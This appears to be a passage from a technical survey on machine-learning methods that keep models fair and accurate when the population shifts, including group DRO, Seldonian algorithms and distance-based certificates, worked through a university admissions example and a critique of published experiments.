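In the min-max objective, q need not range over all mixtures. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, let the user choose any subset. Federated learning trains a central model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones, and each device or cluster of devices corresponds to a demographic group. How much data a phone contributes depends on factors such as whether it is online or charging, so the training proportions may poorly reflect who will use the model.

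Mohri and colleagues show with a small example that more data does not remove this problem. Suppose the features are useless, everyone in one group has label 1, and half the people in the other group do. If the training data are an even mix of the two groups, the model that fits them best gives label 1 a probability of 75%. Its logarithmic loss in the second group is 0.837. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693 in both groups. The difference in the second group, log(2/√3) or about 0.144, remains with unlimited data.

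When Q has only a few corners, a university can use the corner rule to run group DRO, treating each corner population as a group. The results for the single-GPA model are as follows.

| Mixtures that training guards against | Predicted GPA | Squared error in A | Squared error in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the training mix, 30% B | 2.88 | 0.264 | 0.718 |
| Between 30% and 60% B | 2.76 | 0.308 | 0.666 |
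| All mixtures | 2.60 | 0.410 | 0.640 |

In the last row, B's error is only slightly lower than in the row above, while A's is much higher. If the population stayed at 30% B, guarding against all mixtures would raise the overall error from 0.401 to 0.479.

A wide set of mixtures also weakens the theoretical guarantees available from a finite sample. *Agnostic Federated Learning* bounds the gap between the worst loss in the data and the true worst loss. According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), this bound depends on the smallest number of examples from any one device, so it is loose when each device has only a few hundred. When there are very many devices and all mixtures are allowed, Mohri and colleagues recommend combining devices into clusters.

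Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, limit how rare a group may be, and need no record of who belongs to which group. The user chooses a minimum size α₀, say 10% of the training population. The method then minimises the loss in the worst subpopulation of at least that size, whatever features define it. If ℓ(X) is the expected loss for people with features X, the worst case equals

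min_η { E[max(ℓ(X) − η, 0)] / α₀ + η },

which is the average of ℓ(X) over the 10% of people for whom it is highest. No training example can count more than 1/α₀ = 10 times as much as it did originally.

This method protects against covariate shift because it assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of each label in every subpopulation. Under demographic shift, that chance can differ between subpopulations. Suppose B makes up 30% of the training data. The candidate set then includes a population with B's exam scores, but with the success rates of A and B combined at each score. If applicants from B succeed less often than applicants from A with the same scores, the method can underestimate the model's error in B.

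Duchi and colleagues discuss this weakness and extend the method to allow for unmeasured causes that differ between groups. The obvious alternative, letting the worst subpopulation depend on labels as well as features, is often far too cautious. If the subpopulation must include at least 10% of people, any classifier that is wrong about 10% of people has a worst-case error of 100%, because the worst subpopulation can consist entirely of people it misclassifies.

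### Changes within groups and unavoidable errors

All the versions of group DRO so far trust the training data to represent each group. Konti and colleagues drop this assumption by letting each group's distribution move up to a distance ρ_t from that group's training data:

min_θ max_q Σ_t q_t max_{P within ρ_t of group t's data} E_P[loss].

The method uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In each round, the algorithm now first searches near each training example for an altered version on which the model does worse, with a penalty for moving far. It then updates the group weights and the model as before. This could protect a university whose new scholarship attracts applicants from the same racial group but with different scores than before. For neural networks, however, the user sets the penalty and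 not the distance, and so cannot directly enter a forecast such as "scores may rise by five points".

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which appeared in the single-GPA example. Group DRO gave all the weight to B because GPAs vary more there, and no single prediction could have reduced B's error below 0.64. The 2026 method estimates the lowest loss achievable in each group, subtracts it from that group's loss, and minimises the largest remainder. In the example, the lowest losses are 0.25 in A and 0.64 in B. The remainders are equal at a prediction of 2.8, where the errors are 0.29 in A and 0.68 in B.

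Comparing a model's loss on each group with the lowest loss achievable for that group is a sensible way to find out whether training has neglected a group. It is less suitable for a safety specification, because a cap on errors covers all errors, including those no model could avoid. The lowest losses are also estimates. The method trains separate models for each group, tests them on held-out data, and then lowers the resulting losses by a margin for sampling error that its developers describe as a heuristic.

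Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, apply group DRO to data without recorded groups. A tabular foundation model is a network, pretrained on many tables, that predicts a new row's label from labelled rows supplied with it. Kim and colleagues cluster the network's internal representations of the training examples, separately for each label, and treat the clusters as groups. They then update only 8,320 of the network's parameters, about 0.016%. A university that may not record race could use this method, but it could not easily narrow the set of candidate populations, because a forecast of the racial mix gives little information about the sizes of the clusters.

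### An objective is not a constraint

Group DRO returns the model with the lowest worst-group error it can find, however high that error is. Suppose the university requires the single-GPA model to have an average squared error of at most 0.60 in each group. No prediction achieves this, because the error in B is always at least 0.64. A method that enforces the limit has to report that there is no solution, whereas group DRO still returns 2.6.

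With a limit of 0.70, any prediction from about 2.36 to 2.84 is acceptable. A constrained method can choose 2.84, the most accurate of these for the training population, with an error of 0.275 in A. Group DRO returns 2.6, with an error of 0.410 in A, because it keeps reducing the worst group's error after meeting the limit.

The two approaches also tend to measure different things. A safety specification might cap false positives among women, while group DRO normally minimises a general prediction loss. Two racial groups can have equal losses even though most errors in one are false positives and most in the other are false negatives. Minimising the false-positive rate instead would not help, since the best model would then predict failure for everyone.

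The university could still use group DRO to train a promising candidate model and then test it on fresh data against g and τ. Any guarantee about the model would come from that test.

### Fairness under every weighting of the data

Mandal and colleagues assign each training example i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and consider a set W of such weightings. They look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss among those whose unfairness is at most τ under every weighting in W. For demographic parity, unfairness is the difference between the weighted rates of favourable decisions in two groups of S.

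The algorithm consists of two nested games between a learner and an opponent. In the outer game, the opponent adjusts the weights to raise the loss, and the learner responds with a classifier that has a low loss under those weights and is fair under every weighting in W. The inner game finds this classifier. The opponent picks the weighting and the pair of groups with the largest unfairness and imposes a penalty if that unfairness exceeds the limit, and the learner adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss and the penalties so far. The final result is a random choice among the classifiers from all the rounds.

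W contains infinitely many weightings, so Mandal and colleagues round each weight up to the next value in a list where each value is 1 + γ times the one before. A classifier that is fair under all the rounded weightings is also fair under the original ones, except that the fairness gap may be up to 4γ larger. The number of rounded weightings still grows exponentially with the number of training examples, so the opponent cannot try them all.

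The opponent searches for the most unfair weighting by solving linear programs. A group's weighted rate is the weight on its favourable decisions divided by the group's total weight. This ratio is not linear in the weights, but it becomes linear once the total is fixed. The opponent therefore solves a linear program for each pair of groups at each point on a grid of possible group totals, and keeps the most unfair weighting. For a fixed number of groups, the number of programs grows as a power of log n, where n is the number of examples.

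Mandal and colleagues prove that after 36n/τ² rounds, the inner game gives a classifier with a gap of at most 2τ under every weighting in W. Its loss is within a constant multiple of τ of the best that a robustly fair classifier can achieve. For τ = 0.05 and n = 2,000 examples, about the sample size in their experiments, the proof requires 28.8 million rounds. The experiments ran 5 rounds for demographic parity and 10 for equalized odds, so the theorem does not cover the classifiers tested. Each round also requires solving a problem that is NP-hard in general, for which Mandal and colleagues used logistic regression as a practical substitute. The theorem applies to weightings of the training sample, so it gives no confidence level for new people.

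The paper's formal definition of W includes every possible weighting, which makes the fairness requirement too strict. If a classifier gives different decisions to a man and a woman in the training data, a weighting that puts half of the total weight on each makes the rate of favourable decisions 100% for one sex and 0% for the other. To avoid this, a deterministic classifier must give every man the same decision as every woman, so it must be constant on the training data. A randomised classifier has little more freedom, since the chance of a favourable decision can differ by at most τ between any man and any woman.

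For equalized odds, the same argument applies separately to people with each label. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the training data therefore also qualifies, but a non-constant classifier that makes some mistakes does not.

Mandal and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on a much narrower set. Each example's weight could differ from 1/n by at most a chosen percentage, and the total weight of each group of S stayed the same. If S and T are the same attribute, this is the reverse of demographic shift, because it changes the mix of people within each group but keeps the group proportions fixed.

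Their method can still be adapted to demographic shift by giving everyone in the same T group the same weight, so that the weightings correspond to the populations q. This offers a way to handle demographic parity between men and women when the racial mix changes, where checking only the corners can miss the worst population. Once the overall proportion of women is fixed, the rates for both sexes are linear in q. Solving a linear program at each point on a grid of possible proportions of women would therefore find the worst racial mix to within the grid's precision, even with many racial groups.

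### Keeping the overall rate steady

Suppose the university has places for 60% of its applicants and admits everyone who gets a favourable prediction. The overall rate of favourable decisions then matters as well as fairness, and Taturyan and colleagues control both. With two groups, the overall rate R(π) changes linearly from the first group's rate, r₀, to the second's, r₁, as the second group's share π rises from 0 to 1, so it stays constant only under demographic parity.

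The user chooses a target rate t and a probability distribution for π, and the method limits the average squared distance from the target:

E[(R(π) − t)²] = (r₁ − r₀)² Var(π) + (E[R(π)] − t)² ≤ c.

The first term measures how much the rate moves with the mix, and limiting it alone would be equivalent to limiting the demographic parity gap. The second measures how far the average rate is from the target. If π is equally likely to take any value from 10% to 90%, the earlier example model, with rates of 80% and 40%, has an average rate of 60%. With a target of 60%, the second term is zero and the first is 0.0085, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 9.2 percentage points. With a target of 70%, the typical deviation is 13.6 points. Reducing the typical deviation to one point would require a gap between the groups of at most 4.3 points.

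To find a suitable model, Taturyan and colleagues first train several classifiers, each on data reweighted to a different value of π, and then blend their predictions. For example, a third of a model with rates of 80% and 40%, combined with two thirds of a model with rates of 50% and 70%, has a rate of 60% in both groups. The rates of a blend are linear in the blending weights λ_k. The method checks the constraint at m values of π by requiring

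√(Σ_j (R_λ(π_j) − t)²) ≤ √(mc),

where R_λ(π_j) is the blend's overall rate at the jth value, estimated from the data. Minimising a linear objective under a limit of this form is called a second-order cone program. Such programs are convex, so standard solvers can find the best blend without getting stuck at a merely local optimum. The objective is linear because it uses the weighted average of the classifiers' losses, which is never lower than the loss of the blend itself.

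Taturyan and colleagues also include a classifier that always gives a favourable decision and one that never does. Mixing the two in proportions t and 1 − t produces favourable decisions at a rate of exactly t in every population, so a solution always exists. Unlike a Seldonian algorithm, the method therefore always returns a model, but that model may decide largely at random when the constraint is strict.

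The resulting bound holds at the same time for every share in the chosen range. With high probability,

|R(π) − t| ≤ (√c + e) × (1 + |π − μ| / σ_π),

where μ and σ_π are the mean and standard deviation of the chosen distribution of π, and e allows for sampling error. The bound is tightest at the mean and grows towards the ends, where a remaining gap between the groups has most effect. With √c at one point, no sampling error and π between 10% and 90%, it is one point in the middle and 2.7 points at the ends.

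Sampling error has a large effect on the bound. Suppose the second group is 30% of the training data, the method blends 30 classifiers and checks 10,000 values of π, and the user wants 90% confidence. If the university measures the rates on 10,000 people, the formula gives a bound of about 51 points at the ends of the range, which is almost no guarantee. With a million people, the bound is about 8 points. The theorem also assumes the classifiers are fixed before anyone measures their rates, so the university needs separate data for training and measuring.

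### Inputs and promises

All the methods in the table also need labelled training data.

| Method | What the user supplies | Objective or constraint | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Group labels | Minimise the highest group loss | Convergence to the best worst case if the loss is convex; no limit on how bad it is |
| Agnostic federated learning (Mohri and colleagues) | Separate data from each source; a set of mixtures | Minimise the loss under the worst mixture in the set | A bound on the worst loss for new data, loose if a source is small and all mixtures are allowed |
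| Minimum group size (Duchi and colleagues) | A minimum size α₀; no group labels | Minimise the loss in the worst subpopulation of at least that size | An upper bound on that loss, if labels depend on features in the same way everywhere |
| Group DRO with changes inside groups (Konti and colleagues, 2025) | Group labels; a penalty for altering examples | Minimise the loss under the worst mixture of altered groups | Convergence under standard assumptions; no limit on the loss |
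| Excess loss (Konti and colleagues, 2026) | Group labels; candidate model types for estimating each group's lowest loss | Minimise the largest excess over the lowest achievable loss | No limit on the loss in any group |
| Fairness under reweighting (Mandal and colleagues) | Fairness attribute S; tolerance τ; a set W of weightings | Minimise the worst loss, with unfairness of at most τ under every weighting in W | A gap of at most 2τ on the reweighted training sample after enough rounds |
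| Steady overall rate (Taturyan and colleagues) | Labels for two groups; a distribution of shares; target t; limit c | Minimise an upper bound on the loss, with the overall rate close to t | With high probability, a bound on the distance from t at every share in the range |

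## Candidate sets defined by distance from the training population

The methods so far mostly rely on the user to name the groups and forecast their proportions. Some changes cannot be expressed as a new mix of groups. Giguere gives the example of an image classifier that receives pictures from a different kind of camera after deployment. The user can still assume that the deployment population will not differ too much from the training population, and define Q as every population within some distance ρ of the training population.

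### What a distance measures

Write P for the distribution of the training population and P′ for that of the deployment population. A distance between them is a number that is zero when the two are identical and grows as they give more different probabilities to the same cases. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P′‖P) = Σ_z P′(z) log(P′(z) / P(z)),

where z runs over all possible cases. The ratio is how many times likelier a case has become, and the divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the deployment population.

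In the earlier example, the mix changed from 70% A and 30% B to 40% A and 60% B. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.4 log(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.192. If nothing changes inside a group, this is also the divergence between the full populations, because every applicant from the same group has the same ratio. (KL is not strictly a distance, since swapping the two populations gives 0.184.)

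With two groups and within-group invariance, setting ρ = 0.192 is equivalent to letting group B make up anything from about 5% to 60% of applicants. Without within-group invariance, the set is far larger because it also contains populations with the same racial mix as the training population but different exam scores, a different success rate or a different share of women, as long as the total divergence stays within 0.192.

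### Bounding the change in an average

Giguere builds Seldonian algorithms for such sets. They rest on an older result, which says that if KL(P′‖P) ≤ ρ, then for every c > 0

E[H′] ≤ E[H] + (ρ + log E[exp(c(H − E[H]))]) / c.

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which implies that for any function f, the average of f under P′ is at most KL(P′‖P) + log E[exp(f)], where E is the average under P. Setting f = c(H − E[H]) and dividing by c gives the bound. The bound holds for every positive c, so the user can pick the c that makes it lowest.

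For the model whose false-positive rate among women is 16% in training, the lowest bound on that rate at ρ = 0.192 is 42%. The change in racial mix with this divergence would raise the rate only to 22%.

The formula requires the exact distribution of H, which a university with a finite sample does not have. Giguere's solution starts from the high-confidence upper bound on E[H] that an ordinary Seldonian algorithm already computes. It then takes the worst result over every distribution of H whose mean is at most that bound. If the data show only that the rate is at most 18%, the resulting bound rises from 42% to 45%. The method assumes that H takes finitely many values, so it does not need the much more complicated distribution of the features.

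Many specifications concern an average within a subgroup, such as women. For these, ρ must limit the change within the subgroup, because a limit on the whole population can allow larger changes there. If women fall from 50% to 40% of applicants, some kinds of women can become 1.5 times as common among women even if no kind of applicant becomes more than 1.2 times as common overall.

Few users could say whether 0.192 is a sensible radius, so Giguere lets them instead state a factor γ such that no event will become more than γ times as likely as it was in training. This implies KL(P′‖P) ≤ log γ, because the divergence is an average of logarithms that are all at most log γ. A lender, for example, might be willing to say that future applicants will be at most twice as likely to default.

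Converting γ to a KL radius is convenient but loosens the bound. If γ = 1.2 among the women who would fall short of a 3.0, a false-positive rate of 16% can rise to 19.2% at most, but the bound from the corresponding KL radius of 0.182 is 41%. To meet a 20% cap under the KL bound, a model would need a training false-positive rate below about 3.9%, although 16.7% is low enough when γ is used directly.

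Giguere tested the algorithms with γ = 1.2 on the Brazilian students, using sex as the fairness attribute and leaving out race. In each trial, the algorithms trained on a random sample. An adversary then reweighted the whole population, within the factor of 1.2, to make each model as unfair as possible. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms returned models that were safe on the original population but often unsafe on the reweighted one. The robust algorithms' models stayed safe, but they were less accurate, and the algorithms needed more data to return a model instead of No Solution Found.

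Requiring models to stay safe after the shift seems to explain little of the lost accuracy. For all but one of the fairness definitions, Giguere found that the best model that stayed safe after the shift was almost as accurate as the best model that was safe only before it, but the algorithms did not find these models. Giguere suggests that more data would help. It would narrow the confidence intervals, but even unlimited data would not remove the waste in converting γ to a KL radius.

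### Limiting the change within each fairness group

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, use a separate radius ρ_s for each group of S. They treat the deployment population as chosen by an adversary within these limits, so they do not need to predict how people will react to the model, for example by changing their behaviour to get a loan.

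Their measure of unfairness does not depend on group sizes. If only the proportions of women and men change, every ρ_s can be zero and the gap stays the same, as we saw in the algebra for S = T. A change in racial mix, by contrast, alters the distribution of applicants within each sex.

For demographic parity between two groups, the gap at deployment is at most

training gap + Σ_s √(β_s(1 − β_s) Var(w_s)).

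Here β_s is the rate of favourable decisions in group s in training, and w_s(x) is the frequency of features x in that group at deployment divided by their frequency in training. The bound holds because the change in a group's rate is the average of (w_s − 1)Ŷ over that group's training data. Since w_s averages 1, this is the covariance of w_s and Ŷ, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. Chen and colleagues state the result for covariate shift, but neither demographic parity nor the argument depends on labels.

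Suppose a model accepts half of the women and half of the men, and the racial mix within each sex shifts from 70–30 to 40–60. The variance of the weights is at most 0.43. Under the bound, each sex's acceptance rate could move by up to 33 points, so the gap between them could grow from zero to 65 points. If within-group invariance also holds, each rate could move by at most about 21 points, and the gap could not exceed 43.

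A second bound covers label shift, where the frequency of positive labels in each group changes by at most ρ_s. With two groups, the gap grows by at most

Σ_s ρ_s |TPR_s − FPR_s|,

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Label shift leaves both rates as they were, so each extra percentage point of positive labels changes the group's rate of favourable decisions by TPR − FPR points. With rates of 80% and 20%, and a change of up to 10 points in each group, the gap can grow by 12 points. An accurate classifier has a larger difference between the two rates than a random one, so greater accuracy weakens this guarantee. The bound is close to the truth when the two groups move in opposite directions, and too high when they move together.

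Chen and colleagues warn that a user cannot add the two bounds when features and labels both shift, unless the user knows something about the populations in between. This limitation matters because, as Barrainkua and colleagues note, most real shifts combine several kinds of change.

### Changing only the proportions of subgroups

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bound a finished model's loss with the Hellinger distance,

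√(1 − Σ_z √(P(z)P′(z))),

which runs from 0 to 1. The change in racial mix from 70–30 to 40–60 has a Hellinger distance of 0.216. Besides limiting this distance to ρ, they require each label to be equally common in every group of S at deployment.

Their main case, "sensitive shifting", divides people into subgroups by S and label. The distribution within each subgroup stays the same and only the proportions change. This is demographic shift with T defined as the combination of S and label. Let k_s be the share of group s at deployment, r_y the share of label y, p_sy the training share of the subgroup and E_sy the model's average loss in it. Because labels are equally common in every group, the subgroup's deployment share is k_s r_y. The certificate is the largest value of

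Σ_s Σ_y k_s r_y E_sy, subject to Σ_s Σ_y √(p_sy k_s r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ².

The proof replaces a search over all distributions with a search over a few proportions. This replacement is exact, so the certificate equals the worst loss in the set.

Suppose half of the students are women, and 60% of men but 40% of women succeed. The model's error rates are as follows.

| Subgroup | Share in training | Error rate |
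| --- | --- | --- |
| Men who succeed | 30% | 10% |
| Men who fall short | 20% | 20% |
| Women who succeed | 20% | 30% |
| Women who fall short | 30% | 10% |

The overall error is 16%. With ρ = 0.2, the worst population is 68% women, 68% of each sex succeed, and the error is 20.2%. If the user also requires women to make up between 40% and 60% of the population, the certificate falls to 19.8%. There is no certificate for ρ below about 0.07, because no population that close to the training population has equal success rates for the two sexes.

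Kang and colleagues state that the maximisation is convex, so standard solvers can be trusted to find the worst case. This can't be true for every model. Suppose a model is wrong about every woman who succeeds and every man who falls short, and right about everyone else, and that ρ = 1, so the distance limit excludes no population. The error is 100% if everyone is a successful woman or everyone is an unsuccessful man, but 50% halfway between, when k and r are all one half. A solver could stop at a local maximum below the true worst case and report a certificate that is too low. With two groups and two labels there are only two unknowns, so searching a fine grid is an easy safeguard. In the paper's tests, the certificates were usually close to the worst loss among 30,000 randomly generated populations.

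In "general shifting", the features within each subgroup may change as well. If subgroup i moves by a distance ρ_i and its share goes from p_i to p′_i, the total distance is within ρ exactly when

Σ_i √(p_i p′_i)(1 − ρ_i²) ≥ 1 − ρ².

Changes in subgroup proportions and changes within subgroups therefore count toward the same allowed distance. Kang and colleagues bound the worst loss in each subgroup using its mean loss, its variance and the largest possible loss. They then search over ways to divide the allowed distance. The overall bound is looser because the bound within each subgroup may not be tight.

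Both certificates limit the loss, and a low overall loss can hide a large gap between groups. But if the error is at most ε in every subgroup, the gaps for demographic parity and equalized odds are also at most ε. Kang and colleagues also require equal success rates, because a model can satisfy both criteria perfectly in such a population, which makes it a good place to look for bias learned from the training data. This requirement is harder to accept, because if women and men still succeed at different rates next year, the real applicants are not in the candidate set and the certificate does not cover them.

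### Moving people's features

KL divergence is infinite if the deployment population contains anything that had zero probability in training. If every exam score rose by half a point to a value never seen in training, no finite ρ would be large enough to include the new population. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, avoid this by using the Wasserstein distance, which is small when everyone's scores rise slightly.

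They assign an infinite cost to any change in S or in the label, and prove that every population in the set must therefore have exactly the training proportions of each combination of S and label. Only the features can differ, which is close to the reverse of demographic shift. If T is race and S is sex, a population with a new racial mix can still fall inside the set, because the new mix can appear as a change in the scores of women and men, but only if the proportions of successful and unsuccessful women and men stay the same.

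Suppose each person's features may move by at most ρ, and women receive favourable decisions more often than men. The worst gap is then the current gap plus two quantities:

- the share of women whom the model rejects but who are within ρ of the decision boundary
- the share of men whom it accepts but who are within ρ of the boundary

The proof uses duality, which turns the search over whole populations into a separate worst case for each person. The adversary moves a person across the boundary whenever doing so is possible and widens the gap. If the gap is 3 points and the two shares are 5% and 4%, the worst-case gap is 12 points.

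The user can instead limit how far people move on average. The adversary then moves the people who widen the gap most per unit of distance, so the worst case is easy to compute once everyone's distance to the boundary is known. Small groups are very vulnerable under this limit. If women are 5% of applicants, moving a tenth of them by two points averages only 0.01 points per applicant, yet it changes their rate of favourable decisions by 10 percentage points. When there are people right up to the boundary, the worst gap grows quickly at first, roughly with the square root of the radius ρ, so cutting ρ to a quarter only halves the added gap.

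Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the worst gap around the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the population the sample came from. To cover a later shift too, the user has to add a margin to ρ. This margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but it also depends on a constant that is hard to know in practice. In each of 10,000 trials, they trained a model on 1,000 credit applications drawn from the dataset, and the worst-case estimate usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset. These trials tested protection against sampling error but not against a later shift, because the full dataset was not a changed population.

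### Certificates and constraints in training

A certificate bounds how badly a given model can behave in Q, while training under a constraint means finding a model that stays within a given limit. The same formula can serve both purposes. A training algorithm can compute the certificate for each candidate model and reject those above the limit, or add the certificate to the loss as a penalty, as Kang and colleagues suggest. A penalty encourages a low value but doesn't guarantee that it falls within the limit, so the final model still needs to be checked.

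A certificate with 95% confidence for one model chosen in advance loses that confidence when an algorithm searches thousands of models for one that passes the check on the same data. Giguere's algorithms deal with this by training on one part of the data and testing on another. The guarantee of Ehyaei and colleagues holds for all models in the class at once, so it still holds after the search.

The university can also use the constraint to certify a finished model, by finding the largest ρ at which the model still passes instead of fixing ρ. For the model with a 16% false-positive rate and a cap of 20%, the largest KL radius is about 0.0056. If only the racial mix changed, that radius would allow group B to grow from 30% to 35% of applicants, though the model is safe until B reaches 50%. A radius of about 0.087 would cover growth to 50%, but it would also include populations where the model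 is unsafe.

### High probability or on average

Under a Seldonian guarantee, the algorithm will rarely return an unsafe model. Some newer methods instead guarantee that the average loss will be within the tolerance. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this second kind of guarantee for a system that replaces a safe policy with a better-performing one. A policy is a rule, often partly random, for choosing actions.

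Their method caps the ratio of any action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe policy. This cap is much like Giguere's γ. It starts low, so the new policy is almost the same as the safe one at first. The algorithm raises the cap as long as the estimated loss stays within τ, where the estimate uses reweighted data from earlier policies plus an allowance for the next unseen case. The expected loss is then at most τ plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one data point were replaced. The system causes this shift itself, and its size is known. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of people or questions stays the same, so it would not protect a university against demographic shift.

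The average is over the data used to set the cap as well as over new cases, so individual training runs can exceed the cap even when the average meets it. Suppose 80% of training runs returned a model with a false-positive rate of 15%, and the other 20% returned one with a rate of 40%. The average would be 20%, but one run in five would break a 20% cap. Now suppose 95% of runs gave a rate of 20% and the rest gave 100%. That would satisfy a Seldonian guarantee with δ = 5%, yet the average would be 24%. So neither guarantee implies the other at the same tolerance. An average guarantee of 1% would imply the Seldonian one here, because rates above 20% in more than 5% of runs would push the average over 1%.

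Prinster and colleagues found that their related method for controlling average error kept more correct statements in medical answers than Learn Then Test, a method with a high-probability guarantee. Average-error guarantees usually appeal for this reason, and they suit an organisation that trains many models, where good ones can offset bad ones. A university that trains one model and uses it for years has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee, because its applicants don't benefit from the better models that other samples would have produced.

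### When the set is too large

The main objection to distance-based sets is that a radius large enough to include the real population also includes many populations that will never occur. The table shows the worst false-positive rate for the model whose false-positive rates are 10% in A and 30% in B. Every set in the table contains the population with 60% B. The distances apply to women who would fall short of a 3.0.

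| Candidate set | Worst false-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Between 30% and 60% B, nothing else changes | 22% |
| Between 30% and 60% B, and KL of up to 0.005 within each group | 26% |
| All mixtures of A and B | 30% |
| No case more than twice as likely as in training | 32% |
| KL of up to 0.192 | 42% |
| Hellinger distance of up to 0.216 | 43% |

The last three sets give worse results than a population made up entirely of group B. The reason can be seen in the worst population in the KL set, where the women whom the model misjudges are 2.6 times as common as before, whatever their race or scores, and all the others are less common. No recruitment policy or migration would select people by whether this particular model is wrong about them. With a larger radius, the bound approaches 100% and becomes uninformative. The same concern arises with real data, since one of the bounds in Chen and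 colleagues' comparison with census data was useful only for some decision thresholds.

Adding structure removes most of these populations, and the worst rate in the first row of the table is about half of those in the last two. However, the assumed structure has to be true. If a scholarship changes who applies from group B, the 22% bound no longer holds, while a large enough KL radius might still cover the change. This is a serious drawback, but it is often worth accepting, because a bound of 42% would lead the university to reject a model that is safe in every year it is likely to see.

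The second row is a compromise that keeps the forecast of the racial mix but lets each group change a little, so the false-positive rate can reach 13% in A and 35% in B. Konti and colleagues' version of group DRO, which uses a Wasserstein distance for each group, has the same form. The university would still have to choose the allowance of 0.005, but it could compare applicants from the same group across past years to see how much they have tended to change.

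## Experiments with simulated changes in population

To test a robust method, researchers need a deployment population that differs from the training population in a known way, and they usually make one from an existing dataset. They train a model on part of the data, change the proportions of the demographic groups in the rest, and measure how the model behaves. For example, if the data are 70% group A and 30% group B, drawing 400 people at random from A and 600 from B simulates a population that is 60% B. Importance weights have the same effect on averages, without the extra randomness of a new draw.

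In both versions within-group invariance holds by construction, because the old and new populations draw their members of each group from the same data. The researchers also choose both the new population and the candidate set Q, so they can make sure that Q contains the new population. The experiments can therefore test whether a guarantee holds when its assumptions do. It may not, since software can contain mistakes and practical algorithms often replace exact bounds with approximations. Shifty's published implementation, for instance, uses Student's t-test, which is exact only for normally distributed data. Simulations also show how often a method returns no model and how much accuracy it loses, which theory rarely predicts.

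Experiments with simulated changes in population can't show whether next year's applicants from group B will resemble this year's, or whether a university could have specified the right Q beforehand.

### The Shifty tests

In 2022, Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian exam data from the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) and on Adult Income, which contains census records of 48,842 people in the United States. The task for Adult Income is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used five fairness definitions, including demographic parity and disparate impact, each with its own tolerance. They set the allowed failure probability δ to 5% and ran 25 trials of each experiment.

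In each trial, Shifty used one part of its training data to choose a candidate model and the other part to test whether the model was fair across Q. In some experiments the shift was known, so Q contained only the exact new proportions. In the others, Shifty received an interval for each group's proportion, and the researchers judged the model on the population within those intervals where it appeared most unfair.

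Shifty returned no unfair models, whereas existing fairness methods, including an ordinary Seldonian algorithm, returned models that became unfair after the population shifted. With enough data, Shifty's models were about as accurate as the others. With less data it often returned No Solution Found, and in some experiments it kept doing so as the data grew. Giguere and colleagues attribute those results to strict tolerances.

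Comparing the results for known and unknown shifts does not isolate how much accuracy is lost through uncertainty about the future population, because the exact proportions in the known-shift tests lie just outside the intervals in the unknown-shift tests. The two kinds of test therefore require safety on different populations, and a model that passes one may fail the other. If the exact proportions lay inside the intervals, every model that was safe throughout the intervals would also be safe at those proportions, and any further loss of accuracy could be attributed to the uncertainty.

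The description of the Adult experiments is also inconsistent about the interpolation factor, which determines how far the intervals extend from the training proportions. The text gives 0.25, but the intervals in the paper's table correspond to 0.5. Someone who repeated the experiment from the text would therefore test a narrower candidate set than the one in the table.

### What 25 trials can establish

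Zero failures in 25 trials is limited evidence that an algorithm keeps its failure rate within the promised 5%. An algorithm with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would produce that result 28% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would produce it 7% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above about 11%. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 trials without a failure.

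Testing demographic parity and disparate impact on two datasets with two kinds of shift gives eight experiments and 200 trials. If none of those trials fails and all are independent, the average failure rate is below about 1.5%. The trials aren't fully independent, because every trial on a dataset draws on the same people, and one experiment could have a high failure rate even if the average is low. Even so, the pooled result is much better evidence for Shifty than any single experiment.

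Twenty-five trials are plenty for judging the methods that did badly. A method with a true failure rate of 5% would have less than a 1% chance of failing five or more times in 25 trials.

The failure count is harder to interpret when some trials end in No Solution Found, which is safe by convention and so can't count as a failure. Suppose an algorithm returned a model in only 10 of 25 trials and all 10 were fair. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of the models it returns could still be unfair. This would not violate the Seldonian guarantee, which concerns all runs, including those that return no model. With δ = 5%, an algorithm that returns no model in 90% of runs is allowed to return an unfair model in half of the remaining runs.

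A university that receives a model would probably want to know how often returned models are unfair, so it would be useful to report failures as a share of returned models as well as of all trials.

### Small groups and refusals

The small size of one racial group may have contributed to the refusals, along with the strict tolerances. This group made up only 0.2% of the training population in the Brazilian data, or about 87 students if we apply that share to the whole dataset, but the intervals allowed it to make up as much as 30% of the deployment population. To certify a model for that population, Shifty has to give each of these students 150 times the usual weight, so its estimate depends heavily on a few students.

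The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. If outcomes vary about as much in every group, it is approximately

n / Σ_t (q_t² / p_t),

where n is the actual sample size, q_t is group t's proportion at deployment and, in this formula only, p_t is its proportion in training. When the proportions don't change, the sum is 1 and the effective sample size is n. In the earlier change from 30% to 60% B, the sum is 0.4²/0.7 + 0.6²/0.3 ≈ 1.43, so 1,000 people are worth about 700.

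The smallest Brazilian group alone contributes 0.3²/0.002 = 45 to the total, and the other groups bring it to about 46. For Adult, the most demanding population in the intervals gives a total of only about 1.5.

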